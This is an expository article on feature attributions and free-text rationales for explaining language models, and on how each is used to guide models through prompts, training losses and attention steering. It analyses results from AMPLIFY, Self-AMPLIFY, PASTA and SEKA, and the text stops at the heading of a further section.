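# Feature attributions and free-text rationales as guidance for language models

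## The two kinds of explanation and what each tells a model

Feature attributions and free-text rationales are two ways of explaining why a language model produced a particular output. A feature attribution gives each token of the input (a word or a piece of a word) a number for how much it affected the output. A free-text rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, written by a person or a model. Both began as aids for people inspecting models. Researchers have since used both to guide models, to supplement the correct answers that models ordinarily learn from.

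Suppose a classifier reads the review "The film was not great" and labels it negative, with a probability of only 0.1 for "positive". Explanations of the two kinds might look like this (the case and its numbers are invented):

| Feature attribution (effect on the probability of "positive") | Free-text rationale |
|---|---|
| The 0.00, film 0.00, was 0.00, not −0.45, great +0.05 | "Great" is praise, but "not" reverses it, so the reviewer did not like the film. |

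The attribution scores come from a procedure run on the classifier, so they can be traced to what it computed, but they don't link "not" to "great". The free-text rationale does link them, though someone who had never run the classifier could have written it.

### Computing an attribution

The simplest method, "gradient times input", is based on linear models, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. A neural network has no single weight per feature, so the method uses the gradient instead, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. It multiplies that rate by the input number. Text enters a network as vectors of numbers called embeddings, so a token's score is usually the sum of these products over the entries of its vector.

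*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a simple example where a gradient-based score goes wrong. A function rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1 because of x, but the function is flat there, so the gradient is zero and so is the score. A classifier that is already very confident can be on a flat stretch like this.

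Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, to the actual input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, i is the index of one input number, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). In the flat-curve case with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the whole change, F(x) − F(x′). A program approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. For text, they recommend an all-zero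 embedding as the baseline, though they acknowledge that it doesn't correspond to a valid input.

Attribution scores can reveal cues that a person asked to justify a label would never offer. In one test, on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they seek, the attributions picked out "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, as anyone would expect, but also the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

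Removal methods need no gradients. The simplest, occlusion, deletes or masks one token at a time and records the change in the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), deletes random subsets of the words, runs the model on each resulting text, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the texts closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, positive for words that support the label and negative for words that count against it. One classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

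"Not great" is about the smallest example of that problem. Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, handle it by averaging over every combination of words. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present, and N for the full set of n tokens. The score of token i is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

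The bracket is the difference that token i makes when added to the words in S. The fraction weights each S by the share of all orderings in which exactly those words come before i.

Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.5 with neither word present, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.9 with "great" alone and 0.1 with both. There are two orders in which to add the words:

- "Not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it comes first (0.5 to 0.4) and by −0.8 if it comes after "great" (0.9 to 0.1). The average is −0.45.
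- "Great" changes it by +0.4 if it comes first (0.5 to 0.9) and by −0.3 if it comes after "not" (0.4 to 0.1). The average is +0.05.

The two scores sum to −0.40, exactly the change from 0.5 to 0.1. Occlusion instead deletes each word in turn from the full phrase, which gives −0.8 and −0.3. These sum to −1.1, almost three times the actual change, and "great" now has a clearly negative score. Both sets of scores are correct, because occlusion measures the effect of "great" when "not" is already present, while the Shapley value averages its effect with and without "not".

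Both lists leave out the interaction between the two words. If the Shapley scores added up, "great" alone would give 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, but the actual figure is 0.9. Together, the words give a probability 0.7 lower than their separate effects would suggest, and the Shapley value assigns half of that difference to each word (−0.1 − 0.35 for "not", +0.4 − 0.35 for "great"). Anyone given only the two scores learns their size and sign, but can't tell that "great" is strong praise on its own and that "not" reverses it.

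Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must sum to the output, absent features must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows must never lose credit. The proof does not guarantee that dividing credit among features is an informative way to describe the model. Calculating the values exactly requires an output for every subset of the words, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra word. In practice, programs therefore sample subsets or use Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method of estimating all the scores at once by weighted regression.

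Integrated gradients are also justified by axioms, but they can give a different answer from Shapley values. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others had found counterexamples to the original proof that integrated gradients are the unique method of their kind, and they supply new sets of axioms that do single the method out. Attribution methods also often disagree on real text.

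Attention weights seem to offer attribution scores with little extra computation, because a transformer already computes them to set how much each position draws on every other position. The objection is that attention is only one of the routes by which a word can affect the output, and that the network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each position by the time it applies the weights. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recounts the debate that followed. Jain and Wallace looked for alternative explanations of similar decisions on individual inputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised that test and trained whole models that mimicked the original's predictions but gave different explanations. Recent work sometimes combines attention with other signals. The method in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled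 Retained Information* (2026) multiplies attention-derived token weights by gradients.

Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, which have one output to explain. Pramanik and Bastian (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that the methods transfer poorly to models that write text one token at a time. For such models, the scores can cover only the prompt, with the words already generated held fixed, or those words as well. According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the same method yields a different map in each case, and descriptions of published methods often omit this choice. The quantity to explain can also vary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer separate scores for a single next word, the whole distribution over next words, and the model's uncertainty.

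### What a written reason adds, and what it lacks

Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) describe two datasets in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* that show the difference well because they contain both free-text rationales and highlights. A highlight is a subset of the input's words marked as the reason for a label, and keeping only the top-scored tokens of an attribution produces one. In e-SNLI, one of the two datasets, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One item pairs a description of a blond child kneeling on a couch with the claim that the child has brown hair. A highlight could mark "blond" and "brown hair". The annotator's free-text rationale explains the relation between them, that one rules out the other.

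The other dataset, CoS-E, has multiple-choice questions that need common sense. One question is what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape, and the correct answer is "full of air". The written rationale is that air cannot stay in an object with a hole in it. Selecting words from the question could not convey this fact, because the question doesn't contain it. Rationales can also lay out steps that each depend on the one before, while a list of scores can't include intermediate results.

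Attribution methods can recover some of this structure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that score pairs of tokens or phrases. A score for the pair ("not", "great") would record the −0.7, but it wouldn't show that the relation is negation or include any outside fact.

The weakness of a rationale is that it has no measured link to the model's computation. If a model writes its reasons before answering, which is chain of thought, the reasons are at least part of the text from which the answer follows. If it answers first, the explanation is a post-hoc rationale, written after the answer has already been computed. Neither order guarantees an accurate account, and experiments have found models omitting factors that influenced their answers. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a separate text generator trained on human explanations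 will tend to produce convincing output, because its training data rewards that, but with no assurance that the output reflects the model it is explaining.

A verbalized attribution, which is a score list turned into prose, falls between the two kinds. *Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) puts the highest-scoring tokens into a fixed sentence stating that these keywords are important for predicting the answer. The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) has a second model write an account from an image of the scores and a short summary of them. Unlike the fixed sentence, which only repeats the top of the score list, this account may add something, and a reader then cannot tell what was measured from what the second model added.

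### Explanations by people and by models

Every kind of explanation covered so far has a human version and a machine version, and they describe different things. A model's attribution describes the model. A person highlights the words that ought to decide the label, whatever the model did with them, so the highlight describes the task. This difference is easy to miss because much of the literature calls a highlight a "rationale". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark that brought together seven datasets with human highlights, uses the word this way.

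Human explanations are appealing for teaching a model because they can correct the model as well as describe it. An attribution that lists "charles" is a finding about the network, and training another network to imitate it would pass on the fault. But human explanations are slow to produce and imperfect. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a document-classification study in which marking highlights took annotators twice as long as labelling alone, and they warn that a person who can give the right label cannot always give a valid reason for it. People also disagree about which words matter. In ERASER, agreement between annotators ranged from about 0.62 on the common-sense questions and on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 on fact-checking (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

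### Four channels into a model

An explanation can reach a model through its prompt, an extra term in its training loss, or a reward, or as text the model learns to write.

Putting explanations in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. Bhan and colleagues show the model a handful of solved problems, each in the order question, explanation, answer, and then pose a new question. A rationale can be used in this format as it is, but an attribution must first be put into words, which is the purpose of the keyword sentence.

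The loss is the number that training tries to make small, normally a measure of how wrong the model's labels are. Explanation regularization adds a second part to it:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \sum_i \mathrm{dist}(a_i, \hat{a}_i)$$

where aᵢ is the given score for token i (for a human highlight, usually 1 or 0) and âᵢ is the model's own attribution for that token. Training then pushes the model to rely on the marked words. This channel suits highlights because each score belongs to one input token. A free-text rationale has no such correspondence, as Chan, Zeng and colleagues point out in *KNIFE* (2022). Their way round it is to let a teacher model read the rationale and then train a student, which never sees it, to match the teacher's internal states.

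When an explanation is used as target text, the model must produce it along with the label. Both kinds of explanation can be used this way, since a model can learn to mark words or to write sentences. Chan and colleagues argue that producing the explanation can conflict with producing the label, so the model may write a rationale that doesn't support its own label, or run the two together so badly that the label is lost.

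In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. The reward is often one number for the whole answer. Token scores can divide that number among the words responsible for it, while a written critique can explain why the score was low or describe what to change.

### Terms for judging an explanation

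Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs explained by punctuation and make better decisions, so the explanations would be useful even though they were all unfaithful. They also ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

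The usual tests of a highlight remove words and watch the model's confidence. In DeYoung and colleagues' notation, m(x) is the probability the model gives to its predicted label on the full input x, and r is the highlight:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after deleting the highlighted words, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, and a small drop is good. In the film review, the predicted label is "negative", with a probability of 0.9. If "not" is highlighted, deleting it leaves "great" and lowers the probability to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. Keeping only "not" gives 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.3. Highlighting "great" instead swaps the two scores, so "not" is the better highlight on both measures.

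ERASER applied these measures, averaged over highlights of several lengths, to attention, simple gradients and LIME. Attention agreed best with the human highlights on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven, meaning that the words it highlighted mattered least to the model's output. One weakness of these tests is that a text with words cut out may be unlike anything the model has seen. The tests also don't carry over to free text because, as Sun notes, a written reason isn't part of the input and so can't be deleted from it.

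Faithfulness scores are also a poor guide to which human highlights help models learn. Hartmann and Sonntag report a study in which human highlights often failed both removal tests, but models could still improve by learning from highlights that failed the sufficiency test.

Simulatability is how much an explanation improves someone's predictions of the model's other answers. In the older form of the test, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and its explanation and guess what the model decided on that same input. A rationale ending "so the reviewer did not like the film" makes that guess trivial because it gives away the answer instead of supplying information that helps to find it. This problem is called leakage. Chan and colleagues raise a related worry about supplying rationales as input, which is that producing a correct rationale for a new question is nearly the same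 as solving it.

Highlights can also leak the label. The e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence when the second followed from it, and at least one word in each when the two conflicted. When neither was true, they could mark words only in the second sentence. A model given the highlights can therefore infer the label "neutral" from an unmarked first sentence, without using the text itself.

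### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no direct comparisons of the two kinds of explanation in their survey. The few that exist are easy to misread unless they hold several things constant for both kinds.

A fair comparison of the two kinds of explanation has to use the same examples for both, because the choice of solved problems in a prompt can change accuracy by itself. Bhan and colleagues therefore gave the methods they compared the same set. The comparison also has to convey both kinds to the model in the same way. One study in the survey used only highlights and found that training on them as targets needed more examples than using them in a loss term and did slightly worse.

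Information content is harder to equalise. If a rationale supplies a fact about air and punctured balls that the highlight cannot, the rationale may do better only because that fact was useful. In e-SNLI, the problem is instead that the two kinds of explanation overlap, because the instructions encouraged annotators to reuse their highlighted words in their sentences. A study that tried both kinds on e-SNLI found similar results, and Hartmann and Sonntag suspect the overlap is the reason. Knowing the correct label also gives a writer more information. If the writer of one explanation knew the label and the writer of the other had to guess it, the comparison is partly between right and wrong labels.

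Comparisons of explanations also need to control for length. DeYoung and colleagues cut each score list to the average length of the human highlights for that dataset, so that no method could look better by marking more words. Length matters as much in prompts, perhaps more, because a model that imitates three-step rationales writes more before it answers than one that imitates a list of keywords, and the extra writing may help regardless of what it contains.

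The last requirement is a random explanation in the same format, such as randomly chosen keywords in the same template or a fluent rationale for a different question. ERASER's results on e-SNLI show why this is needed. Deleting words in order of attention gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.105, which might pass for modest evidence of influence, but random scores gave 0.081. Gradients and LIME were further above random, at 0.180 and 0.437.

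## Explanations in the prompt: keywords against written reasons

A few-shot prompt shows a model several solved problems before a new question. An answer-only prompt gives each problem's question and correct answer. A chain-of-thought prompt adds a written rationale between the two, and the model then writes its own rationale before answering the new question. This can raise accuracy a great deal on reasoning problems, but someone has to write the rationales, and on some language tasks they have lowered accuracy. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, proposed an automatic replacement called AMPLIFY. It uses an attribution method to pick keywords from each solved problem, then inserts them into a fixed sentence that serves as the explanation.

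### How AMPLIFY builds its prompt

Gradient-based scores require access to a model's internals. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the two models Krishna and colleagues wanted to improve, had no such access. Even with access, calculating the scores for models of that size requires a lot of compute. AMPLIFY therefore takes its scores from a small proxy model, by default GPT-2, with about 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on the task.

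The solved problems come from a labelled validation set. The large model answers the questions in the set, and AMPLIFY keeps the ones it gets wrong. It then ranks these by a Misclassification Confidence Score (MCS), which measures how confidently the proxy gets them wrong:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(x) = f_{\text{wrong}}(x) - f_{\text{correct}}(x)$$

Here f_wrong(x) is the probability the proxy assigns to the incorrect label it predicts for question x, and f_correct(x) is the probability it assigns to the correct label. If the proxy assigns 0.8 to the wrong label and 0.1 to the right one, the score is 0.7. The questions with the highest scores go into the prompt, on the theory that the proxy's worst mistakes provide the strongest corrections.

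For each chosen question, gradient times input scores every token by how much it supports the correct label in the proxy, even though the proxy predicted another label. AMPLIFY averages the token scores within each word and keeps the five highest-scoring words. A template then turns these words into a sentence, called a verbalized attribution. For a review that praises a film's great story and amazing visuals, the sentence would list "great" and "amazing" as important clues for predicting the label. The sentence goes between the question and the answer, where a chain-of-thought prompt has its rationale.

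GPT-3.5 sees up to ten solved problems with keyword sentences, then writes a keyword sentence for the new question. It generates these keywords as text, without any attribution method being run on the test question. They often include phrases such as "red wire", although the examples list single words. The attributions in the examples therefore teach GPT-3.5 to quote words from the question before answering. They don't show how it reached any particular test answer.

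### AMPLIFY's results on GPT-3.5

Most of the seven tasks test language understanding. In Snarks, the model picks the sarcastic sentence. In Causal Judgment, it predicts what a typical person would say caused an event, and in Ruin Names, it picks the comical alteration of an artist's or film's name. The other tasks cover logical fallacies, translation errors, common sense, and a synthetic puzzle about coin flips. The table shows the percentage of questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly.

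| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY | AMPLIFY, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 |
| Causal Judgment | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| Ruin Names | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 | 66.2 |
| Formal Fallacies | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 | 46.7 |
| Salient Translation Error Detection | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 | 53.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| Coin Flip | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
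| Average | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 62.0 |

AMPLIFY has the best score on every task, though its lead over answer-only prompts ranges from 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA to 18.5 on Causal Judgment. Two of the three largest gains, on Causal Judgment and Snarks, come from very small test sets, where one question changes the score by almost three points. The Snarks percentages are consistent with a test set of 36 questions, of which GPT-3.5 got 27, 25 and 33 right with the three kinds of prompt. The Causal Judgment percentages are consistent with 38 questions, with 22, 24 and 29 right.

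The prompts differed in their solved problems as well as their explanations, so the table does not show that keywords are better explanations than written reasons. For chain of thought, Krishna and colleagues used published rationales written for earlier researchers' example questions. For AMPLIFY, they chose questions that the large model had got wrong. The number of examples may also have differed, and this affects the score. With five keywords per example, AMPLIFY averaged 72.6 with ten examples and 69.4 with five.

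On multi-step arithmetic, by contrast, chain of thought did better than AMPLIFY. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, answer-only prompts scored 22.7, AMPLIFY 27.4 and chain of thought 43.5. Krishna and colleagues expected this because attribution methods aren't designed to explain a chain of calculations. They present AMPLIFY as an alternative only for language-understanding tasks, where good chains of thought are hard for people to write.

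### Where AMPLIFY's gain could come from

The last column of the table comes from an ablation, a test that changes only one part of the method. Krishna and colleagues picked the solved problems at random instead of by MCS, apparently still from among the large model's mistakes. They kept the keyword sentences, but the average fell to 62.0, 1.2 points above answer-only prompts and slightly below chain of thought. The keyword prompts did worse than answer-only prompts on four of the seven tasks. So nearly all of the advantage depended on which examples were in the prompt.

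Krishna and colleagues don't report a control that uses an answer-only prompt with the same top-ranked examples. This control would show whether the selected examples help as much without any keywords or only in combination with them.

The effect of the ranking is also odd. Choosing the examples with the lowest MCS gave an average of 69.8, close to the 72.7 for the highest. A random draw should mix high and low MCS and so give a similar average, but its average was about 8 points below the lower figure. GPT-3 shows the same pattern, with 65.4 for the lowest MCS, 67.2 for the highest and 59.3 for random examples. Krishna and colleagues conclude that less confident mistakes can also provide useful corrections, but this doesn't explain why a mixture does worse than either extreme. Perhaps examples from the middle of the ranking are unhelpful, or perhaps the random draw wasn't limited to mistakes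 after all.

The proxy's poor performance on the tasks is also a reason to doubt the keywords themselves. GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 38.8 percent on Snarks, where guessing gives 50. Keywords and examples from this version still brought GPT-3.5 to 88.8 percent, one question short of its best result. Krishna and colleagues think GPT-2 understands enough language to produce useful explanations. They may be right, since a model can pick out relevant words without being able to combine them into an answer, but GPT-2's accuracy is no evidence for this. Fine-tuning the proxy raised GPT-3.5's average over all tasks from 65.4 to 72.7 percent. However, the proxy chooses both the examples and the keywords, so the improvement could have come from either.

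The choice of attribution method made a modest difference, with averages between 68.6 and 72.5 across four variants of the gradient method. In another ablation, Krishna and colleagues chose the examples whose keywords most affected the model's output when altered, a rough test of faithfulness. These examples gave 69.7, so the most faithful attributions didn't produce the best prompt.

### Keywords and rationales on the same examples

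Self-AMPLIFY, the follow-up by Bhan and colleagues, removes several of these uncertainties. It uses open models small enough to explain directly, so the keywords come from the same model that is later prompted with them. The models were Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B.

For the keyword version, DeepLift (an attribution method that measures each token's contribution relative to a baseline input) scores the words of each solved problem, and the six highest-scoring words go into the keyword sentence. For the free-text version, the model receives the question with its correct answer and writes a three-step post-hoc rationale. DeepLift also explains the correct answer, so neither version has an advantage from knowing the label. Both kinds of explanation appear in the same position in the prompt and accompany the same solved problems, usually eight per prompt with the 7B models.

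Bhan and colleagues also gave those problems to two earlier methods. One was AMPLIFY, with keywords from a fine-tuned BERT, another small language model. The other was Auto-CoT, in which the model writes step-by-step rationales without knowing the correct answer, so the prompt may contain wrong answers. For each of five datasets, the solved problems came either from questions the model had got right with a plain prompt or from questions it had got wrong. The table averages each method's accuracy over these ten combinations.

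| Model | Plain prompt | Auto-CoT | AMPLIFY (BERT keywords) | DeepLift keywords | Post-hoc rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 65.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 50.8 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.9 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 40.6 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 39.1 | 41.6 |

On all three 7B models, keywords beat the plain prompt and rationales beat keywords. Rationales lead keywords by 4.4 points on Mistral, 1.6 on Zephyr and 4.0 on Gemma. In the GPT-3.5 table, keywords beat rationales, but the chain-of-thought prompts were at a disadvantage because they used different examples. AMPLIFY's keywords beat the plain prompt by 4.5, 7.2 and 0.9 points on the 7B models, compared with 11.9 on GPT-3.5. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but one would expect a smaller gain here if the choice of examples had produced part of the original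 one.

The examples probably didn't produce all of it. Plain prompts averaged 51.5 when built from Mistral's mistakes and 55.5 when built from its correct answers. For Zephyr, mistakes did better (52.4 against 49.2). Showing a model questions it had got wrong therefore didn't reliably help without an explanation, although Bhan and colleagues didn't rank the mistakes by MCS as AMPLIFY does.

Small test sets are again a problem. Bhan and colleagues list 39 test questions for Snarks and 36 for Causal Judgment, but the published percentages only fit totals of 36 and 38, respectively. With plain prompts, Mistral scored 31.6 and 36.8 percent on Causal Judgment, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. DeepLift keywords raised these scores to 55.3 and 52.6 percent. Much of that gain only brings Mistral back to the level of guessing, and it could be due to a fault in the plain prompts just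 as easily as to better causal judgment.

The other three datasets, which test general knowledge and common sense, had about 300 test questions each. On these three, keywords added 1.8 points to Mistral's average, 6.4 to Zephyr's and 1.9 to Gemma-7B's. Rationales added 4.5, 7.3 and 6.7 points. The order is therefore the same without the two small datasets, but the benefit of keywords for Mistral falls from 7.5 points to 1.8.

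The comparison between keywords and rationales has two further weaknesses. First, each figure comes from a single run, and the published significance tests compare each method only with the plain prompt. When Bhan and colleagues later ran DeepLift keywords ten times on Mistral, the average was 57.7, which is 3.4 points below the single run. That drop is nearly as large as the difference they found between keywords and rationales. Second, the three-step rationales are longer than a list of six keywords, and no control measured the effect of the extra text.

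Gemma-2B gained little from any explanation, and its scores with all four methods were within about 1.5 points of those with the plain prompt. Bhan and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to reason well enough to use the explanations.

### Keywords chosen at random

The ten runs on Mistral were part of a comparison with random keywords, which AMPLIFY did not include. Bhan and colleagues kept the same sentence and solved problems and still gave the correct answer, but drew the keywords at random instead of using an explanation method. They compared these with keywords chosen in three ways: by DeepLift, by KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), and by asking the model to list the most important words given the correct answer.

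| Source of the keywords | Average accuracy on Mistral-7B |
|---|---|
| DeepLift | 57.7 |
| Listed by the model itself | 57.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 57.5 |
| Random | 54.6 |

Scores were about 3 points higher with sensibly chosen keywords than with random ones. The difference is small but fairly consistent, as DeepLift keywords beat random ones in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and example type and tied in the tenth. Within individual combinations, the standard deviation between runs was roughly 2 to 8 points, so the difference could easily have failed to show up in a single run.

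How much the format contributes is harder to determine, because the ten-run experiment did not include a plain prompt. If the plain prompt would have averaged 53.5, as it did in the main experiment, random keywords would add about 1 point and real ones about 4, so most of the small gain would come from the choice of keywords. But DeepLift scored 3.4 points lower in the ten runs than in the main experiment. If the plain prompt had also dropped that much, to about 50, random keywords would add about 4.5 points and real ones only another 3. Both estimates fit the published numbers. Random keywords may also do harm by teaching the model to quote irrelevant words, in which case part of the 3-point difference comes from avoiding that harm.

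In the experiment, Mistral did equally well with words it listed itself and words found by tracing or sampling its computation. The words seem to help only if they are plausibly relevant to the question, and faithful attribution is just one way to find them. A text-generating model can supply them with less computation, though it doesn't always follow the requested format.

Bhan and colleagues hypothesize that post-hoc rationales did best because small models can explain their answers faithfully, but they didn't test the faithfulness or quality of any explanation. They also cite earlier work in which low-quality rationales with wrong reasoning still raised accuracy. They included no random control for the rationales, so it is unclear how much of the 4.4-point lead on Mistral depends on the rationales' content.

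They recommend post-hoc rationales when accuracy is the only aim, and attributions when someone needs to check faithfulness, since established tests exist for lists of words. This advice applies to the solved problems in the prompt but not to the answers, because the model writes the keywords for each test question itself, as with AMPLIFY. In one example, a person called Bailey is doing badly at work and wants to feel better. With one keyword prompt, the model listed "not doing", "work" and "perspective" among its keywords and correctly answered that Bailey was worried. With another, it listed words including "but", "describe" and "Bailey", then wrote that they were not enough to settle the question. Checking whether such words influenced the answer would require running an attribution method on that test question. Bhan and colleagues propose a comparison of this kind as future work.

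Putting a list of keywords into a fixed sentence is also a crude way to verbalize an attribution. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) prompts a model to turn the important sentences and tokens into one fluent explanation, but it compares explanations by simulatability, not by whether they improve answers.

All of these prompt results come from old models. AMPLIFY was tested on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Self-AMPLIFY on open models released in 2023 and 2024 with at most 7 billion parameters. Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, even without examples to imitate, so the answer-only prompt is a less natural baseline for them. Neither set of experiments can show whether a keyword sentence would still help these models.

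### Marking words through attention

A prompt can only describe which words matter. With access to a model's internals, it is possible to act on the marked words directly, by making the model attend to them more while it generates its answer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced a method of this kind called PASTA. A user marks part of the prompt, and PASTA changes the attention weights in some of the model's attention heads, the units that each compute a separate set of weights. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to token j, the new weight is

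$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if token } j \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α is a number below 1 and C_i rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, which is a strong intervention. If the marked words had 20 percent of the attention in some head, they would now have 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8), or about 96 percent.

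Changing every head this way works worse than changing a few. To choose the heads, PASTA steers each one individually on small training sets from several tasks and keeps those that rank highly on every task. For LLaMA-7B, Zhang and colleagues tried sets of 25, 53 and 86 heads. They tested the steered model on four tasks, two of which required it to follow a formatting or rewriting instruction. In another, CounterFact, the prompt gives an old fact and a new one that replaces it, and the model should answer according to the new fact.

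LLaMA-7B averaged 67.3 with a plain prompt and 73.5 with three solved examples. PASTA reached 85.9 when the tasks used to choose the attention heads didn't include the test task, and 95.5 when they did. Emphasizing the important text with asterisks instead lowered the average to 49.4.

Making a model focus more on one part of the prompt can make it handle the rest worse. Zhang and colleagues marked an instruction to give a person's occupation in JSON, a data format. When the attention heads were chosen with the test task included, the older model GPT-J produced valid JSON in 91.5 percent of cases, up from 28.8 percent with the plain prompt. But it gave the correct occupation in only 18.6 percent, down from 25.1 percent, compared with 72.7 percent when the prompt contained three solved examples. When the heads were chosen without the test task, both figures were higher than with the plain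 prompt.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of this trade-off in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. They model instructions and the rest of the prompt as competing sets of rules, where attention determines how strongly each set applies. In this model, a moderate boost makes the instruction harder for other text to override, but too large a boost suppresses details that the answer needs. Their method, InstaBoost, adds a constant B to the instruction's attention scores before normalization, which multiplies its unnormalized weights by e^B. It does this in every head, which avoids having to search for the right ones. On 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B, they report that InstaBoost matched or beat PASTA and other methods.

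Some of PASTA's advantage has disappeared on newer models. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) reran PASTA on models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with some changes to the scoring. Qwen3 models respond to asterisks, which work better than PASTA on some tasks. For Qwen3-14B, a task about replacing "he" and "she" with "they" gave 98.4 with a plain prompt, 98.9 with asterisks and 91.0 with PASTA. On CounterFact, PASTA still did much better, scoring 76.8 against 45.5 with asterisks and 37.6 with a plain prompt.

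PASTA also uses more time and memory because it needs the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations avoid storing. In a test with long prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it added 1.03 seconds to a running time of 0.55 seconds and 23 gigabytes to peak memory. Li and colleagues propose SEKA, which instead changes the marked tokens' key vectors, the internal vectors that determine how much attention a token receives. SEKA strengthens them along directions learned from pairs of prompts in which the same text is relevant to one question and irrelevant to another. It added 0.03 seconds and raised Qwen3-14B's CounterFact score to 98.9.

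An ablation of SEKA is partly comparable to the random keywords. Li and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones and applied them in every head. On Qwen3-4B, this still raised the CounterFact score from 45.0 to 86.1, but it cut the pronoun score from 93.1 to 42.0. So on CounterFact, crudely disturbing the right tokens achieved most of the gain. But because the tokens weren't random, the test measures how much the method of emphasis matters, not how much depends on marking the right words.

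In the main benchmarks for PASTA and SEKA, the experimenters decided in advance which text to mark, such as the new fact in CounterFact or the opening sentence of a biography, which states the person's occupation. The high scores show what a model can do with a highlight already known to be useful. An attribution method would first have to find those words, and on the questions where guidance is most needed, it would have to rely on a model that gets the answer wrong.

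## Teaching another model to predict the first one's answers

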